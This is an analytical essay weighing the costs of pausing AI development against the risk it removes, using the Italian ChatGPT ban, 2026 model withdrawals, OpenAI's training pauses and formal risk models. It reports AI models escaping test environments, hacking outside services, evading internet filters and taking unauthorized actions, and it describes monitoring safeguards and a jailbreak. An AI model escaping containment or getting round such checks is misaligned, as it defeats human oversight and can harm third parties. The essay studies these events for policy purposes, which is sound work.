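### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On April 1, 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a huge scale to train its models. The authority lifted the ban late that month, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. Because the ban came suddenly and covered only one country, economists could compare Italians with people in neighboring countries.

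In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They measured how the gap in output between the Italians and the others changed when Italy's ban began. Their preferred measure of output was releases, which are finished versions of programs that other people can download.

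"The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology" reports that output by programmers in Italy fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the country banned ChatGPT, and then recovered. This figure covers only releases by programmers who listed an employer or other organization on their profile. About 2.4% of these programmers published a release on a typical day, and the ban lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. The data are compatible with a fall of about 10% to 90%. Broader measures of coding showed no significant change, and neither did releases by programmers who listed no organization.

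Kreitmeir and Raschky think output recovered because people found ways around the ban. Italian searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale on the ban's first working day. Use of hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, was about 9% higher over the week. The explanation is plausible, but the data do not show whether the programmers whose output recovered were the ones who evaded the ban.

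Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It follows over 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison, and covers four working days before the ban and four after it. It classes programmers as less experienced if they opened their GitHub account in 2017 or later. The table gives the change among Italians in percentage points, with the average level in brackets.

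| Programmers | Did any productive work that day | Closed an issue that day | Rate at which projects accepted their code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.6 (23.1%), not significant | −0.5 (1.4%), significant | +0.5 (3.6%), not significant |
| Less experienced | +1.9 (23.4%), borderline | −0.2 (0.9%), not significant | +1.2 (2.6%), significant |
| Experienced | −0.8 (22.9%), not significant | −0.8 (2.0%), borderline | −0.3 (4.7%), not significant |

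The large fall in output no longer appears. For programmers as a whole, the ban is unlikely to have reduced the chance of doing productive work on a given day by more than about 4% of its usual level. The clearest decline was in closing issues, which are mostly bug reports and requests for changes.

Less experienced programmers did slightly more work without ChatGPT, and projects accepted more of it. The effect peaked two days after the ban began and then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not spot, but add that it may simply have distracted them.

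The study provides little evidence about losing AI altogether, because GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available throughout. Kreitmeir and Raschky mention Claude and Google's Bard as other alternatives, although Bard was then open only in the United States and Britain. ChatGPT was four months old. Many programmers now hand whole tasks to AI, and some turned down paid work with METR because they didn't want to do half of it without AI, so the same ban would probably disrupt their work far more today.

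### Nineteen days without Fable 5

In June 2026, a US order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the most capable models in the world, though for less time. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent the order in a letter to Amodei, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The administration said it feared that the models could reach intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia and help them carry out cyberattacks. A US official confirmed the letter, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports.

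The order barred all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) explains that the government acted over a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that let users search software for security flaws. Anthropic replied that the problem was minor and that competing models such as GPT-5.5 could do the same. If so, the ban removed little danger, because attackers could easily have switched to another model.

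ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) describes a "weekslong ban", but no published study appears to have measured what users lost because of it.

The ban probably did little direct harm. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 to the public only three days before the order, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Few customers could have come to rely on it by then, and they still had the models they had been using the week before. For most of them, the ban was more like a three-week delay in release than the loss of a familiar tool.

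The indirect effects may last longer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Businesses that have seen a model withdrawn overnight may also hesitate to rely on AI at all, or pay every month for a second supplier, which would make the next withdrawal less harmful.

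Governments can reduce the disruption by giving notice. When President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, he gave them six months to phase out existing systems, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026). That gives an agency time to test a replacement, time that Anthropic's customers did not have in June. But a government that believes a model is already dangerous cannot easily wait six months.

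### When a company retires a model

Companies often withdraw models for their own reasons. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model with a warmer manner, from ChatGPT. After strong protests from users, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within a week. The company removed it again in February 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

That percentage understates how many people cared, because most ChatGPT users did not pay for it and so could not choose GPT-4o. Even 0.1% of so many users could be several hundred thousand people. Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analyzed 1,482 social media posts from the campaign to keep the model. Some users had built their work around it, while others described it as a companion. Lai found that forcing the change on users helped turn their private disappointment into an organized protest about users'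 rights.

Research on apps designed for companionship gives a better idea of how attached users can become than posts by protesters, which cannot show how the average user felt. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, removed its erotic role-play feature. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found that many users felt their companion had become someone else. These users were more likely to mourn the old version and to value the new one less. In the same research, users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

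When another companion app, Soulmate, closed later that year, Jaime Banks, also at Syracuse, surveyed several dozen of its users. Some described the closure as a death, others were indifferent, and some tried to recreate their companion in a different app. None of these studies compared users' health with that of similar people who kept their chatbot, so they show that some users grieve but not how long the grief lasts.

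These losses are concentrated among relatively few people, as are the high valuations in the consumer surveys. An average calculated as if every user could switch to a rival chatbot would miss most of this harm. But retiring GPT-4o may also have protected some users. Several of the families suing OpenAI over suicides blame conversations with that model, which critics said was too eager to agree with people.

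In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Researchers could learn a good deal by comparing the 17-year-olds who lost access with the 18-year-olds who kept it, but no such comparison seems to have appeared yet.

### OpenAI's two pauses in training

The losses from a training pause are harder to see. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's first pause came after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then resumed the work in stages. On August 7 it concluded that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy.

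OpenAI disclosed the pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, as was much of the work on Astra. Smaller runs, other research and product work continued.

The company used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and from each other, and to monitor its models more closely. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That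 expense continues for as long as the monitoring does, so the safeguards could end up costing more than the two weeks did.

OpenAI writes that the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. The wait for users was short, as GPT-6 Astra was already on the market by September 11. That day, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy demand for the model had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. OpenAI turned those customers away because it was short of computing power, not because it had paused training.

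OpenAI also risked losing ground to Anthropic, which had insisted days before the announcement that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it too had paused training of unreleased models, for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links that pause to two incidents, including a British government security test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. Because both companies stopped some training, neither can have fallen as far behind the other as it would have by pausing alone.

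Nolan also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses but said that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. On September 20 an OpenAI agent got onto the internet again. While practicing web searches on a stored copy of the web, it found a gap in the filters meant to keep it offline and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and, going much further than in August, paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and retested the system, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

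OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after 11 days (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). It no longer lets frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). OpenAI also wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The second escape shows that the first pause had not fixed the underlying problem, although the monitoring and testing that followed may have helped OpenAI respond quickly to the second escape.

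Between the two pauses, Altman said that shifting OpenAI's focus to safety would mean giving something up but would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become. The post describes the pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI has reason to stress what it lost by stopping alone if it wants rules to bind its rivals, and reason to play the loss down if it is preparing to sell shares. Outsiders cannot check what it says about the loss until it publishes how long its releases were delayed.

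### From weeks to years

The small losses in Italy and from the Fable ban are a poor guide to the effects of a general withdrawal, because people could still use other AI systems. If a government shut down every chatbot and coding assistant, programmers could not switch to Copilot and lonely users could not move their companions to another app. Businesses that had replaced staff with AI would have to hire and train people again. The first months would probably be the worst, because some of these losses would shrink as people relearned old skills.

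The costs of a long pause in training grow over time instead, as people's tools fall further behind what they could have had. In the consumer surveys, valuations rose by about $3.30 a month with each month that passed, which gives a rough sense of the scale. Suppose that better models caused all of that rise and that progress would have continued at the same pace. A two-week pause by every developer would then cost each user about 35 cents, while a one-year pause would cost about $240. The longer pause lasts 26 times as long but costs nearly 700 times as much, because users lose more each month than the month before.

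These amounts exclude any losses after the pause. If developers caught up quickly, users would lose little more. If progress resumed from where it had stopped, models would stay a year behind, and users would lose about $40 a month for as long as the lag lasted. A short pause makes catching up easier, since researchers keep their jobs and can prepare the next training run. During a pause of several years, many of them would leave, and investors might stop paying for data centers that nobody could use to train better models.

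The calculation also covers only what users would notice in their everyday tools, not the deaths that make delay so harmful in Bostrom's model. None of these stoppages lasted long enough to show whether a halt causes such deaths, and data on Italian programmers' output could not have shown this in any case.

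## How much danger a pause would remove

Users lose little in the first weeks of a pause in training, but much more if it lasts for years. People hope a pause would lower the chance of catastrophe. Nobody has measured by how much, but we can work out how large the reduction would have to be to outweigh what users lose.

### What a year of delay has to achieve

If launching superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, then in Bostrom's plain model, where 2.5% of people die each year, the first year of delay would reduce the average person's life expectancy by 0.025 × 0.8 × 1,400 − 1 = 27 years if the risk stayed the same. Each percentage point by which the delay lowers the risk adds 14 years. The first year of delay therefore raises life expectancy if it lowers the risk by more than 27 ÷ 14, or about 1.9 percentage points. This threshold and the others below are calculated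 from Bostrom's assumptions and do not appear in his paper.

At today's death rate of 0.76% a year, the net loss is 0.0076 × 0.8 × 1,400 − 1 = 7.5 years, and the threshold falls to about 0.5 percentage points. In Jones's second model, with a utility curvature of 2 and AI that halves the death rate, the threshold is roughly 0.3 points.

On the total view, a pause would need to lower the risk from AI only very slightly to be worthwhile. If the future would last a billion years and nothing else threatened it, a year's delay would lose a billionth of it. With an 80% chance of reaching that future, the delay would have to lower the risk by only 0.8 parts in a billion. If other catastrophes posed a 0.1% risk each year, the required reduction would rise to 0.08 percentage points, a million times as much but still small.

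The table repeats these calculations for other starting risks. It gives the reduction, in percentage points, that would justify the first year of delay.

| Risk of launching today | Bostrom's plain model | Same model, today's death rate | Total view, 0.1% yearly danger from other catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | More than the whole risk | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
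| 20% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

The reduction in risk that safety work must achieve varies fairly little from row to row in percentage points, but a great deal as a share of the original risk. In Bostrom's plain model, a year of research would have to eliminate nearly half of a 5% risk, but only about a fortieth of a 50% risk. Someone who accepts that model and puts the risk at 2% should want to launch at once, because even eliminating the risk would not make up for the deaths during the year.

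Barnett would seriously consider supporting a pause if five years of delay cut existential risk by about ten percentage points, and would oppose one that cut it by 0.001 points. In Bostrom's plain model, a five-year delay breaks even at almost the same figure, 10.3 points, when the risk starts at 20%. At today's death rate, it breaks even at 2.7 points. The running example's reduction of 8.2 points over five years falls between these two break-even figures. Barnett finds a ten-point cut implausible, and it would be impossible on his own estimate that the risk is about 4%.

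### What experts believe about the risk

The latest large set of estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), for which a standing panel answered questions between May 19 and June 10. The experts on the panel are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and staff of policy think tanks. In an earlier round, 277 of them answered, according to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

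The institute asked experts how likely AI was, in two scenarios, to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and the median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and the median expert gave a 5% chance by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

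The eight-point difference by 2100 roughly indicates how much experts think slower progress would reduce the risk. If a pause could lower the risk from 10% to 2%, it would be worth waiting up to three and a half years in Bostrom's plain model, or about 12 years at today's death rate. But in the slow world, AI might stay weak until 2030 because it proves hard to build. An expert who thinks that world safer might not think a government could make the rapid world equally safe by stopping developers for a few years. The catastrophe in the question could also leave most people alive, whereas in Bostrom's model it kills everyone.

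Surveys about extinction give a similar range. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high figures. Estimates also vary with who is asked. People who attended a public event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before it began. A February 2026 survey of 59 people prominent in work on existential risk found a median of 25%, but that figure covers dangers from all sources, not just AI.

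Individual estimates of the danger range from near zero to near certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures for two computer scientists, below 0.01% for Yann LeCun and 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. Many experts are also unsure of their own answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in the panel's forecasts on all subjects came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

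Geoffrey Irving has studied the dangers of AI for almost a decade, at OpenAI, at DeepMind and as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, though he doesn't claim this is precise. He chose the figure because researchers still disagree about the most basic questions, and he expects this to continue until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants developers to pause now. By the thresholds above, someone who shares his estimate would need the first year of a pause to remove very little of the danger.

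Some estimates of the risk depend on whether people act to reduce it. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, repeats a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. To work out how much a slowdown would reduce the risk, we would also need Williams's estimate for a world with one.

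Asking AI systems adds little evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the 2023 question. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers vary far less than the researchers' do, but developers train the models on much of the same text, so the 241 answers may amount to only a few independent opinions.

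These numbers express how strongly people believe something. They aren't measured frequencies, because nobody has ever launched a superintelligence. They can also change drastically depending on how the question is asked. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered in percentages gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 5%. When the question asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the median was about 750,000 times lower.

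### What a month of safety research is worth

Gan models how much of the risk a pause could remove, which even a perfect estimate of the risk itself would not show. The model covers 18 months of development at full speed, from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgment that people have a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI during this period.

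The model adds up the hazard of each month. A total hazard of *H* means a chance of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% chance corresponds to a total of 1.386. If computing power stays constant, a short pause lowers the total, for each month it lasts, by about

*m* × *A* − *w*

Here *A* is the hazard still ahead, *m* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *w* is the hazard of operating the current model for another month. At the start, a month of waiting removes 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, or about a twelfth of the total. As developers advance, *w* grows and *A* shrinks. After about month 16, waiting does more harm than good because the current model is already very dangerous and research has little danger left to reduce.

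In this scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan chose *m* to produce this result, so it is not evidence that a real pause would work so well. The 40% comes from the AI Futures Project, which had judged that strict outside safety assessments could lower the risk to about that level. Gan models that policy as a year-long pause.

The assumed research is also very productive, removing 64% of the later danger in a year, compared with 10% in the running example. If it were a tenth as productive, which is close to the running example, Gan's formula implies that the year's pause would lower the risk only from 75% to about 72%. Because the initial risk is so high, even that reduction would justify the pause on every view in the table.

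The productivity of research matters more if the danger is smaller. If the risk at full speed is 10%, the same pause would lower it to about 4% if research is as productive as Gan assumes, and to about 9% if it is a tenth as productive. A reduction of nearly one percentage point is too small to justify the pause in Bostrom's plain model, but large enough at today's death rate.

### A pause that teaches nobody anything

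If safety research achieved nothing during a pause, the developer would run its current model for another year and then face all the same dangerous steps. With a fixed amount of computing power, this would raise the risk in Gan's scenario from 75% to 75.7%.

But computing power in the scenario keeps quadrupling each year during the pause, so a developer that waits a year can advance about twice as fast at first. It then spends less time running each of the later, more dangerous models. A year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points, even though nobody learns anything during it. A later pause helps less, because the developer spends the year running a more dangerous model. A pause that begins after month 12.8 of the 18 raises the risk.

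People more often cite unused computing power, called "compute overhang", as an argument against pausing. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire. If chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody trains stronger models, AI might advance explosively once the pause ends, and people would have had no chance to learn from living with weaker systems. The AI Futures Project has warned that an international agreement could have this effect when it expires.

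Gan avoids this conclusion by assuming that the danger of an advance depends on its size, not its speed. Speed could easily matter, since researchers who move twice as fast have half the time to notice that something is wrong. Suppose that doubling the speed doubles the danger of each advance. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start would then raise the risk from 75% to about 78% if nobody learned anything from it.

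A government could prevent much of this by also limiting the speed of development after the pause, as in Gan's plan to resume at the original pace. The danger of an overhang is therefore a stronger objection to a pause that simply expires than to one with rules for what follows.

### Whether faster progress is safer

There is also a broader argument that slowing technology down can itself be dangerous. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with a world that already has technologies capable of destroying it. If the yearly danger depends only on how advanced technology is, the total danger depends on how long people spend at each stage.

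Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage in which each year carries a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 10%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 5%. Stopping permanently partway through would make a catastrophe certain sooner or later.

Growth might also help by making people richer, and so better able to afford giving up some consumption for safety. The yearly danger may therefore rise at first and later fall. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is usually positive and "may easily be high".

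This is a good argument against permanent stagnation but a much weaker one against pausing AI. The main result in the 2024 version applies when all technologies speed up or slow down together. A pause on frontier training would hold back one technology while people kept working on safety, vaccines and everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace however fast technology advances. Faster technology can then make a catastrophe certain when humanity might otherwise have avoided it. The running example resembles this case because the launch becomes safer with each year of research.

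The result also concerns the danger of remaining at a stage, which works differently from the danger of moving to the next one. If every new technology is a separate gamble, taking them all sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. According to a passage from the newer version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth adds risk if gambles become disproportionately more dangerous when people take them in quick succession. Launching superintelligence is much more like a gamble than like a stage.

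Their argument does show that waiting exposes people to other dangers, but Binder's *h* already covers these. At 0.1% a year, a two-year pause adds about 0.2 percentage points of risk from other catastrophes, while in the running example it removes 3.8 points from the risk of the launch. A pause helps less when safety research is slow. If research removed only 2% of the remaining risk each year, launching would be optimal under Binder's formula once the risk had fallen to 4.7%. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent.

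### Early models or the finished system

The value of a pause also depends on what researchers can study while it lasts. Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later relies on the "safety windfall" he expects once researchers can work on the finished system.

Gan tests a milder version of the idea, a 12-month pause in which computing power for development goes to safety research instead. If research is equally productive throughout, the best time to begin is the very start, and the pause lowers the risk by 60 points. The start remains best even if research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of what researchers learn from the first models no longer applies to the last ones, the best date moves to month 2, but the gain from waiting is negligible. It is worth waiting until about month 9 only if both are true, and the later pause then lowers the risk by 48 points instead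 of 45.

Bostrom's illustrative figures favor late work much more strongly. In the first months after developers finish the system, the risk falls more than ten times as fast as it did before. His model also assumes that all the danger of an AI catastrophe comes at launch, so a finished system is harmless while its developers hold it back. In Gan's model, a late pause is harmful because an advanced system is dangerous to operate.

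Events in 2026 support Gan on this point. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July broke out of a test environment, so a model can cause harm while still in testing. A late pause can work as Bostrom intends only if developers can contain the system while they study it.

### The pace of safety research

Researchers can track AI's capabilities much better than its safety. In April 2026, the best models could complete software tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half, with an 80% success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. METR reported in November that the length of tasks AI completes with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. The measures differ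 slightly, but the experts probably underestimated the pace of progress. This is a reason to give more weight to their answers about the rapid world, in which the risk was five times as high.

Safety research has no comparable measure. Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but they don't know how a fall in that number affects the chance of a catastrophe.

Amodei argues that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. They also speed up the development of stronger models, so the net effect on danger depends on which work they speed up more. Gan's scenario illustrates how much safety research might have to achieve. It assumes that the danger of operating the newest model would grow about 1,200-fold over the 18 months at full speed if nobody learned to make it safer. It also assumes that safety research at its usual level would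 cut the danger to about a fifth of that level. On these assumptions, safety research could make steady progress while the danger kept growing.

One participant in the forum discussion *We can pause early (before AIs pose significant risk) at little cost* argued that AI's research skills, such as programming and mathematics, are improving faster than AI is becoming misaligned or capable of secret sabotage. If so, AI could do a great deal of safety research before it became dangerous, and an early pause would give up that help. Another participant guessed that the danger would come first, and argued that the harmlessness of current models is weak evidence that a model good enough to double the speed of the most important alignment work would also be harmless.

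OpenAI's pauses offer a little direct evidence, since the safeguards it added during the first pause did not stop an agent from reaching the internet in September. Converting this evidence into percentage points of risk would require knowing how many such escapes would otherwise have ended in catastrophe.

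## How a halt can fail, backfire or become permanent

The calculations so far assume that every developer stops, safety research continues, and the pause ends on the best date. No government or company could guarantee all of that. Bostrom discusses this problem under the heading "theory of second best", an economists' term for the finding that when the ideal policy can't be achieved, the option that looks closest to it may not be the next best.

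In the running example, the pause that is best on the total view lasts 29 years and raises the chance of a good future from 80% to about 96%. Mishaps during a real pause could therefore lower that chance by up to about 16 percentage points before pausing became worse than launching today.

### Evasion, exemptions and enforcement

If a halt covers only some developers, companies may move to another country or continue in secret, and the people who carry on may be less careful than those who stopped. Suppose a secret project breaks the 29-year pause after ten years and launches with a 40% risk, twice the risk of launching today. The chance of a good future is then about 59%. The pause is still better than launching today unless the chance of such a project exceeds about 44%. If the secret project were no more dangerous than a launch today, humanity would be almost exactly where it would have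 been without a pause.

Governments may also exempt national security from the halt. Bostrom fears that this would move AI work from companies to armed forces, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less public oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. This shift could also help a small group use AI to seize power.

Closing these gaps takes a powerful enforcer. Barnett argued in 2023 that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state, though he called this conclusion uncertain. He compared AI to tax havens, which persist despite international efforts to abolish them because a country that refuses to cooperate gains so much. He also noted that the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, and that in computer vision, by one estimate, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result every nine months.

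At those rates, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $6,000 after ten years, and no government could watch everyone able to afford it. But most of that fall comes from better algorithms. If a halt stopped algorithmic progress and only hardware improved, the run would still cost about $60 million. The need for mass surveillance therefore depends largely on whether governments can restrain research. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) considers this much harder than restricting access to chips, because research on algorithms needs little equipment and is hard for governments to monitor.

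Other dangers remain during a pause, and the pause could make them worse. Bostrom warns that a pause could cause a recession and make people more pessimistic, leading them to fight over resources they see as fixed. If these effects doubled the yearly risk of other catastrophes to 0.2%, the best wait in the running example would fall from 29 years to about 23.

Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could do harm. Bostrom worries that people will stop listening to warnings if nobody pauses and no catastrophe follows, or if a pause comes so early that it seems pointless. Campaigners might become violent, AI companies might unite against safety researchers, and governments might respond with paperwork that slows useful products without making anyone safer. Talk of a pause could also convince governments that AI is worth racing for. But he thinks a failed campaign might win more money for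 safety research as a compromise.

Recent events are some evidence against the fear that calls for a pause lose credibility if no catastrophe follows. In March 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. The developers carried on and no catastrophe followed, yet by 2026 calls for a pause had far more support among politicians and AI companies.

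### A leader, a government or the world

Bostrom compares three kinds of pause and finds one relatively attractive, in which the leading developer spends some of its lead on safety. This pause needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up, unless the competitor agrees to stop too. But leads are short, and in the running example, six months of waiting lowers the risk only from 20% to 19%. If the leader already had a finished system to study, the risk would fall to about 13% at Bostrom's illustrative rates of progress.

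A national moratorium can last longer, but it risks bureaucracy, military exemptions and abuse of power. Bostrom thinks it is more likely to end on time if officials adopt it as a practical measure than if it comes from a mass movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A government could instead allow any system that meets a safety standard. Bostrom thinks this is better in theory but doubts that anyone could write the standard precisely enough.

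An international ban could cover military projects and leave developers with no country to move to. This broad reach also makes it the most likely of the three to become permanent, because no rival would be left to pressure countries into lifting it. A looser agreement would avoid this risk, but the work would continue in the countries least willing to cooperate.

Stricter enforcement could make a secret launch less likely but a permanent pause more likely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a loosely enforced 29-year pause has a 30% chance of ending in the dangerous secret launch described above and a 2% chance of becoming permanent. The chance of a good future is then about 83%. If strict enforcement cuts the chance of a secret launch to 5% but raises the chance of a permanent pause to 15%, the chance of a good future falls to just under 80%, slightly worse than launching today.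 Bostrom suggests a more limited deal for a close race between the United States and China. Both countries would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest AI data centers are idle.

### Would a temporary halt end?

Some past moratoriums ended within a few years, and others lasted. Biologists paused some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under safety rules the following year. The US government stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous in 2014 and lifted the restriction in 2017. But after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended its older nuclear reactors for three months, and the suspension became part of a policy that closed its last reactors in 2023. Bans on human cloning have also lasted.

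Barnett expects an AI pause to follow the second pattern. He doubts that developers could meet a legal requirement to prove a new system safe within decades, because a dangerous system might hide its intentions. The longer a pause lasts, the more unused computing power builds up, which gives governments another reason to fear ending it. He also notes that people worried about their jobs or attached to the status quo could take over a pause that others meant to be temporary.

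Bostrom describes how a pause could continue even if everyone still wanted to end it. People often put off an unpleasant step until tomorrow, then put it off again the next day. Even without such weakness of will, a pause could keep being extended if the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, because each new group may have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent these delays, but a single dominant developer or an international body would face little competition.

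A pause could become permanent without any law if investors pulled out. In the LessWrong essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI advances through rising investment and Moore's law, the long-run improvement in computer chips. Investment depends on momentum, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", after which only Moore's law would still drive progress. To wolajacy, never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate existential risk.

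This argument supports a long delay more strongly than a permanent one. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a thousandfold fall takes about 25 years, so progress would continue slowly even without new investment. AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and the late 1980s, and recovered both times. A 25-year slump would be a disaster for many people now alive, but on the total view it is close to the best length of delay, provided that someone kept paying for safety research.

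Three weeks earlier, Katja Grace (2026), who surveys AI researchers about the technology's future, had written in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the chance of AI development stopping for an extremely long time was low. She compared people who worry about this to a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argued that if superintelligence is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it, and that there is no reason to think later generations will be less able than we are to choose it.

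Grace is right that people would remember the benefits, but Germans also remembered what nuclear power was for, and they kept it switched off because they feared it and had other sources of electricity. The comparison with a burning person also assumes that the danger is certain, while wolajacy considers it moderate. How much risk of a permanent halt is worth accepting depends on how great the danger is.

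### How much risk of permanence a pause can bear

Suppose a permanent halt forfeits nearly all future value, and let *q* be the chance that the 29-year pause never ends. The pause is worthwhile on the total view if

(1 − *q*) × 96.2% > 80%

which holds when *q* is below 1 − 80/96.2, or about 17%. With a starting risk of 50% and the best wait for that risk, the limit rises to about 48%. With a starting risk of 5%, it falls to less than 3%. Grace and wolajacy could therefore agree about how likely a pause is to become permanent and still disagree about whether to start one.

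The limit rises if we assume that life without superintelligence would be less bleak. If a permanent halt is worth a fraction *v* of a successful launch, after allowing for all other dangers, the limit becomes 16.2/(96.2 − 100*v*).

| Value of a permanent halt, compared with a successful launch | Highest acceptable chance of permanence |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17% |
| 25% as good | 23% |
| Half as good | 35% |
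| 70% as good | 62% |
| At least 80% as good | Any |

In the last row, a permanent halt is at least as good as launching today at a 20% risk. Whether such values are reasonable depends mainly on what people could achieve without superintelligence. If they stayed on Earth with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, they could expect another thousand years, a tiny fraction of a billion. If they could make themselves safe and settle other star systems without superintelligence, they might lose little. Economists who measure the benefits of AI mostly by income would also choose a high value. In Jones's second model, with a utility curvature of 2 and a halved death rate, life without AI is worth about 71% as much as life after a successful launch.

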